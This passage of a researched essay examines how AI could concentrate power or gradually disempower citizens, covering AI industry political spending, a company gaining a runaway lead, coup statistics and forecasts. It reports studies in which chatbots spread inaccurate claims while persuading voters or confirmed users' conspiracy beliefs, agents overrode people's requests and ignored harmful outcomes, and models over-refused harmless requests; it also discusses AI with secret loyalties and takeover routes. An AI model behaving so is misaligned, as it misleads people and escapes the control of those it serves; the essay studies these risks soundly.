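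After that the industry became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In South Carolina, the largest exception, groups linked to Leading the Future spent over $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

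White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combined AI money with the much larger sums from cryptocurrency firms. The side these industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. This is weaker evidence that voters punished support for AI than it looks, because Republicans did badly overall and Republicans in Congress are much friendlier to data centres than Democrats are.

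The results are good evidence that money couldn't overcome a public that had already made up its mind, but weaker evidence that the money bought nothing. White describes a strategy of giving to near-certain winners, which earns their goodwill. A large fund can also influence politicians without spending anything if they fear becoming its next target. Crypto groups had a reputation for inspiring that fear after 2024, but it suffered when Sherrod Brown won in Ohio despite the more than $64 million they spent against him.

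Lobbying continues between elections and attracts less attention. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. It is also easier for a company to stop a new law than to get one passed, because one committee, 41 senators or a president can block the bill.

The industry could afford to spend far more than it did. The $79 million is roughly what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invest in buildings and equipment every hour. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, and companies may decide to spend less, but they could instead conclude that they had spent too little.

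### A lead that grows

None of this yet gives a company the power to defy a major government. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains how such a company might appear quickly. Just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI that hacks, commits fraud or flies drones. This need is manageable while several companies sell equally good systems. But if one company's AI became far better than the rest, people could defend themselves against it only by using that same company's AI.

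The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for years. Cotra argues that once AI does most AI research, the same gap in months could become a larger gap in ability, because each month would contain more progress.

At today's pace, a three-month lead amounts to a quarter of a year of progress. If research ran ten times faster, the same lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The gap would open gradually, as the table shows for two companies that each speed up tenfold when they reach the same level of ability. Progress is in years at today's pace, counted from the follower's level when the leader speeds up.

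| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5.25 | 2.75 | 2.5 |

The first version of ChatGPT could write a short program if somebody checked it. About two and a half years later, in May 2025, companies were selling coding agents. A government with only the older system could hardly have audited the newer ones.

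The table also contains an answer to Cotra. The follower always reaches the leader's position three months later, so the leader has to do something lasting with its advantage before then. Three months might be enough to break into a rival's computers or make a fortune in the markets, but it is a short time to build a drone factory. If progress slowed to today's pace again, perhaps because the companies ran short of chips, the lead would shrink to three months of progress at that pace. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and the size of the danger depends heavily on it. If progress were only twice as fast as today, the lead would equal six months of progress at today's pace.

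Cotra suggests two ways a company could use a decisive lead. It could sell the police and the army AI with a secret loyalty to the company, of the kind Davidson and his co-authors fear. That would give it force without soldiers of its own. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and have them design weapons that might threaten even the US military.

Companies are trying to automate AI research. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and Anthropic says in its filing that it would lose to its rivals without such automation. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the race might end in three ways. In one, a single developer becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its AI to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which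 repeats another outlet's report, he called that outcome terrible and preferred international oversight, but said OpenAI must not fall behind.

### Who controls the companies

If a company did gain such power, much would depend on who could give it orders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes that investors who buy shares gain no ordinary control over the company.

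Supporters can reasonably say that this lets the founders turn down profitable but dangerous work without shareholders removing them. The refusal to the Pentagon is an example. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust would run the company only after enough founders had left.

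The arrangement isn't unusual. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with about an eighth of its shares, and Google's two founders together hold a narrow majority of the votes at its parent company. Wider share ownership might therefore do less for the public than its advocates hope. If every citizen held a few shares in each leading AI company, the dividends might replace some lost wages, but citizens still couldn't vote out a founder who held most of the votes.

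Depending on a large workforce has limited what even very powerful owners can do. 80,000 Hours mentions that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run, and any of them can object, leak information or leave. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer people who could do that.

### The East India Company

A private company has governed a large territory before. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal with the help of a commander it had won over from his side. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes from perhaps 20 million people. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers under British officers.

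The East India Company outweighed one Indian state after another, but never Britain. It relied on the Royal Navy and needed Parliament to renew its charter, every twenty years from 1793. It also had supporters in Parliament, where many members owned its stock. When it nearly went bankrupt in 1772, the government lent it £1.4 million and imposed new rules in return. Ministers began supervising its rule in India in 1784. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833, leaving it to govern India on Britain's behalf. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the British state took over its territories, army and powers.

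Even if an AI company never matched the United States in power, it could overwhelm a poor country that ran its hospitals, courts and army on the company's systems. The company's home government might not object, just as Britain mostly didn't object to the East India Company's conquests while they were profitable.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The East India Company took control of Bengal while the Mughal empire was breaking up, and few governments today are as fragile. The company's downfall began when its soldiers refused to obey, a problem that an AI company with obedient machines wouldn't face. Finally, Parliament took 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to go from first seriously regulating the company to taking it over fully, whereas in Cotra's argument a government would have months.

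### Company rule or nationalisation

Many people find it hard to believe that a company could rule, because governments still have the means to stop it. Police can arrest a chief executive, courts can freeze the company's accounts, and officials can refuse it permits for power lines. AI also depends on physical goods that governments can block. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, has slowed China's AI industry by keeping ASML from selling those machines there.

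Competition also helps governments, as the Pentagon found. 80,000 Hours adds that runaway progress might never start or might soon slow down, which would let slower companies catch up. It also says that cheaper ways of improving models could bring in more competitors.

A reader named Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering a state. The government might leave the company in private hands but decide what values its AI learns and when it may release a model. This seems plausible, since the United States ran the railways from 1917 to 1920 and took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. But the government's power to intervene has legal limits. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure.

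Governments would also have to act while they still could. An official who wants to nationalise a company needs people who can run its systems. If all of those people work for the company, the state may legally own it while the same executives keep making the decisions. The council in Hadshar's Project Fortress story is in a similar position.

Citizens could lose influence whether an AI company outweighed the state or the state took over the company. In the first case, the company could ignore the laws that voters' representatives passed. In the second, the government would gain the company's income and AI workforce, so it would need citizens' taxes and labour less. Oil is a discouraging precedent, because it protected dictators much more after their governments nationalised the industry.

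The change of 1858 gave Indians little more say in their own government. Their officials now answered to London instead of to shareholders, and Indians could not elect even a minority of their legislators until the twentieth century. British voters did gain something, because Parliament could question a minister about India more easily than it could question a company.

Nationalisation can work better where the public already controls the government. The Norwegian state owns about two thirds of the country's main oil company, Equinor, and Norwegians can vote out the ministers who manage that stake. A president who seized an AI company in an emergency and put its systems under his own office would give voters much less control.

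## Experiments on officials, voters and AI agents

Both routes depend on how people and AI agents behave, whoever ends up owning the most powerful AI. Officials would have to approve what a system recommends, voters would have to let chatbots change their minds or make their decisions, and AI agents would have to carry out orders that a soldier might refuse. Researchers have begun to test whether each group would behave this way, mostly in sessions that last a few minutes.

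### Whether officials catch a system's mistakes

Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review the decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggested that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Green thinks the policies can also do harm, because they give agencies a false sense of security about a faulty system and help the people who sold or chose it escape blame.

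The power to overrule a system may not help if the official who holds it can't reliably tell when to use it. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 40 wrong. The reviewing official reverses half of the wrong decisions, but she also reverses 3% of the 960 right ones, or about 29. After her review, 49 decisions are wrong, up from 40.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and everyone in the largest was a civil servant. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other information that cast doubt on it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

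Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite warning signs. It should have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but they didn't in any of the three experiments. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made them more alert to discrimination.

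This is good news about officials' attitudes, but it is weaker evidence against Green than it seems. A civil servant who trusts an algorithm no more than an expert may still accept bad advice from both. The participants also judged an invented case in a survey, while a real official may have many cases to decide before a deadline.

Advice from language models may be harder to resist because it comes with fluent explanations. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and its subjects were doctors, so it is only weak evidence of how benefits officers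 would behave.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. This is mildly reassuring about the scenario in which plotters use a shared AI adviser to tell officers that a coup has already succeeded. But according to the paper, the danger may also come from decisions higher up in the organisation, which an alert operator can't correct.

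These experiments also leave out the housing ministry's main problem, which is that it has no other plan. Participants who rejected the advice could choose from other options that the researchers had supplied.

### How far a chatbot can move political opinion

Elections give citizens control only if votes express what citizens want. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change what voters want during real campaigns. They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. A brief chat moved people towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

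In an experiment with about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were much larger in Canada and Poland, at around 10 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports a larger set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults each chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model did.

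Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model to pick the replies most likely to persuade. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's permission.

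Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the rate for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, which moved opinion by nearly 16 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* notes that Lin's team also traced the effect more to factual claims than to psychological manipulation.

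*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours each. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points in text chats, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

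AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Readers were poor at spotting inaccurate claims, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

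Most of the effect fades. The table gives the follow-ups that measured the same people twice, including one from a field experiment described below.

| Topic of the chat | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| British policy issues (2025) | Full effect | 36–42% of it after one month |
| British policy issues (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Giving to charity (2026) | 21 pence more of a £1 bonus | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
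| Social media's merits (2026) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |

Even 1.9 points could decide a close election. But someone who wanted lasting influence over the public would have to keep talking to people, and participants in the experiments were paid to listen.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot service, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used a normal version and had one openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

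The single open chat moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved it by 0.034. On a hypothetical ballot about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open chat shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to bring up economic topics. Those likely to encounter it more often did not change their minds more.

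People also rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

Velez's team chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, so hidden persuasion might be even less effective on abortion or immigration. But the team changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also change the chatbot's training or its sources, and could keep this up for years.

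The result is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly steer an electorate through chats about recipes and homework. It is less reassuring about the Apex AI story, in which citizens raise the merger with their AI advisers themselves, so the conversation would be more like the open chat that moved opinion by 0.36. Such conversations are still rare. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

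The same techniques can serve democratic ends. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes chatting with a bot that explained how Republicans think. Across two studies with 1,467 participants, they still felt slightly warmer towards Republicans a week later, by 0.12 standard deviations. The effect was about twice as large among more extreme partisans.

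### People who let a chatbot decide

Suppose a council plans to clear a forest and a voter asks an AI system to write her objection. If she sends it unread and it doesn't say what she thinks, the council doesn't learn her view, and she may lose influence without anyone having tried to persuade her. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain what it calls situational disempowerment, which occurs when people's beliefs about reality are false, or when their judgements or actions don't fit their own values.

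Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations so researchers didn't have to read them. The study was observational, so it can't show whether using Claude made people more dependent or whether dependent people use it in this way.

The most common severe risk, that Claude might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them or wrote messages that the user sent to a partner word for word.

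The users were mostly willing participants who asked for verdicts and scripts and seldom pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its models to win approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. Conversations with these risks became more common in the same data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who send ratings may have changed over that time.

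This evidence bears only indirectly on democracy. Most of the worrying conversations concerned private life, and a person who lets Claude write her break-up message may still decide for herself how to vote. The study also covered only single conversations. Some users said they regretted what they had done, but the study could not track people who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again, so its figures probably understate the actual harm.

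### AI agents that act for people

Even if everyone had a loyal AI agent, companies and states might have better ones. Recent experiments suggest that personal agents may also interfere with one another.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where several people shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs each person had their own agent, and in others a single coordinator agent served everyone. The separate agents mostly did worse, even when they could send one another messages. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 coordinator.

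When teams working with the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In other scenarios, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In most team runs at least one agent overrode a person's request, and in more than half of the runs with Claude models an agent made an unsupported claim about a person.

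Many of these failures were fairly easy to fix. An agent often placed the order before it had read its messages. When it had to read them first, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without changes. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The results are therefore good evidence that personal agents won't automatically represent people well, but only weak evidence that they can't.

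The coordinator's success may matter more for politics than the teams' failures. In the experiments, the coordinator served only the users. In a real city, whoever wrote its instructions would decide whose needs came first, and residents who wanted shorter queues would have a good reason to accept that arrangement.

Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used a game in which players choose between two roads. When AI agents received a shared forecast about the others, they avoided the emptier road, presumably because each expected the rest to take it. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. This is only one game, but the people who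 chose for themselves did better in it than anyone relying on an agent would have.

Teams can be less careful than their members even when they share a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. The agents worked either alone or in a team of one manager and eight programmers, and the researchers ran most set-ups about 30 times.

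With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the lone agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job, tested the whole system less often and were less likely to fix a problem they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have observed it in crowds where everyone waits for somebody else to help.

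Capable models weren't always worse. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the results less well on that task. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification closed most of the gap on both tasks. Srinivasan's team tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

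The finding matters for coups because a plotter could divide the work among agents so that each task looked ordinary. One agent might plan fuel deliveries, another traffic closures and a third camera coverage around parliament. A human clerk might wonder what the closures were for. In the sepsis experiment, agents noticed a harmful outcome and left it alone because it lay outside their task. The experiment involved no illegal order, so it doesn't show that agents would miss a plot.

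### Requests for help in taking power

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and their published rules cover help with illegitimate power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 American and Chinese models refuse to help someone gain power or reduce somebody else's. It used 576 such requests, in settings from families to governments, and another 192 that shifted no power but that a cautious model might refuse.

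The models refused about 3% of requests from people who wanted power without taking it from anyone. They refused about 15% of requests to weaken someone else, and 24% when the user wanted to gain power at someone else's expense. The ranking was the same for all 24 models. The models refused 14% of attempts to take power from an individual and 41% of attempts to take it from a whole society.

This is some evidence that models respond to the taking of power itself. But they also refused 20% of the requests that shifted no power, and models that refused one sort of request tended to refuse the others, so general caution explains part of the result. Models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. A person who could choose freely would pick the model that refused least, so the lowest rate matters more than the average across models. A plotter who needed the army's own systems would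 have less choice.

Every request in PowerBench was a single message that mentioned no illegal methods, so the benchmark does not test a coup, and a low refusal rate does not prove that a model would help to surround a parliament. A high refusal rate is not always good either, because taking power can be legitimate, as when an opposition party tries to win an election. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning it on lowered refusals.

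The odds that the models would refuse a request that shifted power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This might slow AI systems that sought influence for themselves, though an agent could avoid the extra refusals by posing as a human.

Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked 17 models to produce material for one state's covert campaign to influence opinion in another. Most complied at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the material more harmful than the original claim. All but one of the Chinese models complied with requests for claims critical of China, even well-founded ones, 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with requests for comparable harmless claims. Developers, or the governments they answer to, can evidently influence whose power a model will help to challenge.

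### A whole society over years

The longest of these experiments lasted eight weeks and the longest follow-up ten months, whereas gradual disempowerment would probably take years or decades. Nobody has tested what happens when a whole society hands over its work, administration and much of its conversation to AI for that long. The separate results also can't simply be added up, because officials might rely on a system more once their colleagues had left, and voters might argue with a chatbot less if they had used one since childhood.

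A government could get closer to an answer by introducing an AI planning system in randomly chosen towns, much as Weigel randomised tax collection in Kananga. After ten years, researchers could check whether a change of mayor still changed the budget. But a town that wanted to drop the system could hire planners from a town without it, and the national government would still depend on people's taxes and work everywhere. If the whole country had automated, neither of these would be available to help reverse the change, and researchers would have no comparison group.

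## How often each route has occurred and how likely experts think it is

Political scientists have recorded most of the coups since 1950 and many of the takeovers by elected leaders. Those records give a rough idea of how often somebody has ended a democracy on purpose. They contain no case of gradual disempowerment, so any estimate of how likely it is depends on judgement.

### Coups since 1950

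*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts. Of these, 227 succeeded, which the paper defines as the plotters or their agents holding power for at least seven days. Attempts were most common in the mid-1960s, with other peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* (2016) reported that attempts then became rarer but a larger share of them succeeded. Since 2020, soldiers have overthrown governments in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, so the decline may have ended.

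By 2024, the total had grown to about 491 attempts, of which *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 that removed a leader. The total works out at roughly one attempt per country every 25 years. But the average is a poor guide to any particular country. Africa and the Americas had more than two thirds of the attempts up to 2010, while Europe had about a dozen. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy richer than Argentina was in the mid-1970s collapsed for any reason.

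Many coups also take place in countries that aren't democracies. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who study dictatorships, distinguish coups that bring down a whole regime from those in which one officer replaces another as leader of the same regime. After the second kind, citizens have much the same rights as before.

Powell and Thyne's data include only attempts to unseat the sitting executive, so they would leave out the president in the opening scenario, who lost an election and used drones to stay in power. They would also leave out South Korea's crisis of December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within about three hours. Some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag the lawmakers out. This is evidence of how much a leader in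 a rich democracy can still depend on people who might refuse orders.

A success rate of about 50% also makes plotting look safer than it is, because it leaves out plotters who are caught beforehand and any who never start because they expect their officers to refuse. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, keeps a separate dataset that includes thwarted conspiracies as well as successful and failed coups. But nobody can count the plans that presidents dropped because a general was reluctant. If AI replaced the general, some of those plans would become attempts, and the historical attempt rate would underestimate the future one.

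All these totals are provisional. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 before they knew its outcome, and warned that substantial revisions to the data would follow within weeks.

### How democracies have ended

In *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), the political scientist Milan Svolik compared how often military coups and executive takeovers by elected leaders have ended democracies since 1973. He found that takeovers became more common than coups after the Cold War and accounted for about four in five democratic breakdowns in the most recent period.

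Svolik's earlier article *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015) helps to explain the change. He looked for an age after which a democracy's risk of breakdown falls sharply and stays low, and found one for coups but not for takeovers by incumbents. A democracy's old age is therefore fairly good evidence that it is safe from a coup, but not that it is safe from a takeover by its president.

Nancy Bermeo described the same change in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). Open-ended coups, blatant election-day fraud, and takeovers in which a leader suspends the constitution outright had all become less common. Leaders had turned to legal changes that weaken courts and the press, and to tilting elections long before polling day. The share of successful coups that came with a promise to restore democracy through early elections rose from about a third before 1990 to 85% afterwards, but Bermeo found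 that these promises seldom led to a better democracy.

The most recent figures come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden. V-Dem asks thousands of scholars to rate countries on hundreds of questions and combines the answers into scores between 0 and 1. A country counts as "autocratizing" if its score for electoral democracy falls year after year, by more than 0.1 in total. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were autocratizing. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 no longer are.

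Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that begins to decline is more likely to break down than to survive, but the figure of 15 in 28 is weaker support for this than it looks. It may understate the risk, because eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years and have had little time to fail. But a country leaves the list once its decline stops, so the 28 exclude recoveries such as South Korea's and Mauritius's, and the figure may overstate the risk for that reason. The 44 also include Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, where soldiers took over, so this is not a count of executive takeovers, although Nord and colleagues call those the typical process of the past 25 years.

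Hungary shows how slowly such a takeover can proceed. V-Dem classed it as a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010 and as an autocracy from 2018. Its liberal democracy score, which also covers courts and civil liberties, fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025. That was the largest drop among countries that had not recently become more democratic before their decline. Hungary is also far richer than Argentina was in the 1970s, so wealth seems to protect democracies less reliably against elected leaders than against armies.

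The US score fell by 0.22 in two years, mostly in 2025. Since 2000, only six one-year drops in any country have been larger than the US drop in 2025. Five followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of extra powers. V-Dem no longer counts the United States as a liberal democracy, but Nord and colleagues found its elections largely unaffected. The president's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

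Some researchers doubt scores of this kind. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts who assign the scores might have become gloomier or stricter. V-Dem's defenders replied that modern leaders weaken democracy in ways that these facts miss. Both sides could be right about different countries. The dispute casts more doubt on the size of the trend than on the finding that elected leaders now do most of the damage.

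### Why no past count covers gradual disempowerment

Hungary's fifteen-year decline was an executive takeover rather than an early case of gradual disempowerment, even though it was slow and mostly legal. Orbán's party chose each step, drafted the laws and gained from them, whereas nobody at the housing ministry wanted voters to lose their say. A government can also carry out an executive takeover while depending as heavily as ever on its citizens' taxes and work, as Hungary's did. Gradual disempowerment has no documented case, and counting cases like Hungary's would make it look well documented.

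The absence of cases of gradual disempowerment isn't reassuring either, because no country has yet automated most of its work. It would be reassuring if many countries had done so and remained democracies. Oil states are the closest comparison, but they still needed soldiers and civil servants.

There has been no AI-enabled coup either, but history is a better guide to this route, because people have long tried to seize power and AI would change only the means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rich democracies together face ten serious attempts in a century, including those by sitting leaders, and that one in ten succeeds, so one democracy falls. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, five would fall even with the same number of attempts. There would probably be more attempts, since better odds would make them more tempting.

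### The Forethought estimate of November 2026

In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought ranked them as comparable in importance to AI systems seizing power for themselves. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimated the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

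The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers have solved alignment, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who doubts either assumption would need to adjust the figure. For example, someone who gave superintelligence a 70% chance, and solved alignment a 50% chance if it came, would get 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 8%. The total probability would be somewhat higher, because a small group might also take control with AI that was only partly reliable.

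More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes differ a good deal:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI.
- The head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company.

In the first, the dictator is already in office, so no coup or executive takeover is needed. Voters in the democracies would lose control of their future to a foreign ruler even if their own institutions were healthy. The second resembles an executive takeover carried out with an AI company's help.

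Company leaders account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because, as nonplus argues, their own government can notice their growing power and block them. If Ajeya Cotra is right about a fast-growing lead, this number should be higher, because the government might see the danger only after it had lost the means to respond.

The 23% comes partly from gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can make the reasoning easier to check, but small errors in the steps multiply. For example, if a route needs a president to try (30%), a company to agree (40%) and the courts to fail (50%), the product is 6%. If the true probabilities are all a third higher than these guesses, the product is 14%, and if they are all a third lower, it is about 2%. nonplus acknowledges this and calls the ranges wide.

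By the same reasoning, the autocracy route should become less likely if the democracies gained a lasting lead in AI. If firms could hide how capable their best systems were, the company route should become more likely. A law that stopped any one person from commanding military AI should reduce the risk from elected leaders, provided they could not easily repeal it.

The threshold of 25 people also excludes some losses of democracy. If 300 owners, ministers and generals shared control, citizens would have no more say than under 24 rulers, but the outcome would not count toward the estimate. A coup that ended democracy in one medium-sized country would not count either. The estimate is therefore too narrow to measure the danger to democracy. It also includes the case of the foreign dictator, which this comparison of two domestic routes leaves out.

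### Critch's estimate

Andrew Critch, co-author of the "production web" story, has given one of the few numerical estimates that cover a slow loss of control. In an October 2024 post about why he had started working on AI for health care, he put the chance that humanity would not survive the arrival of AI at around 85%. He attributed less of this risk to a sudden loss of control than to "industrial dehumanization", a slow process in which industries replace people until the economy no longer serves human needs.

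The estimate is two years old, and Critch offered it as a forecast he hoped people would prove wrong. It is also an estimate of the chance of extinction. Most of the ways a public could lose its influence would leave everyone alive, and the estimate does not cover how likely those are.

Critch and Tom Davidson rank the dangers in opposite orders. Critch thinks gradual disempowerment is the more dangerous route, while Davidson's rough notes put it well below extreme concentration of power. Both have thought hard about the subject, so their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either judgement.

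### Surveys and forecasting panels

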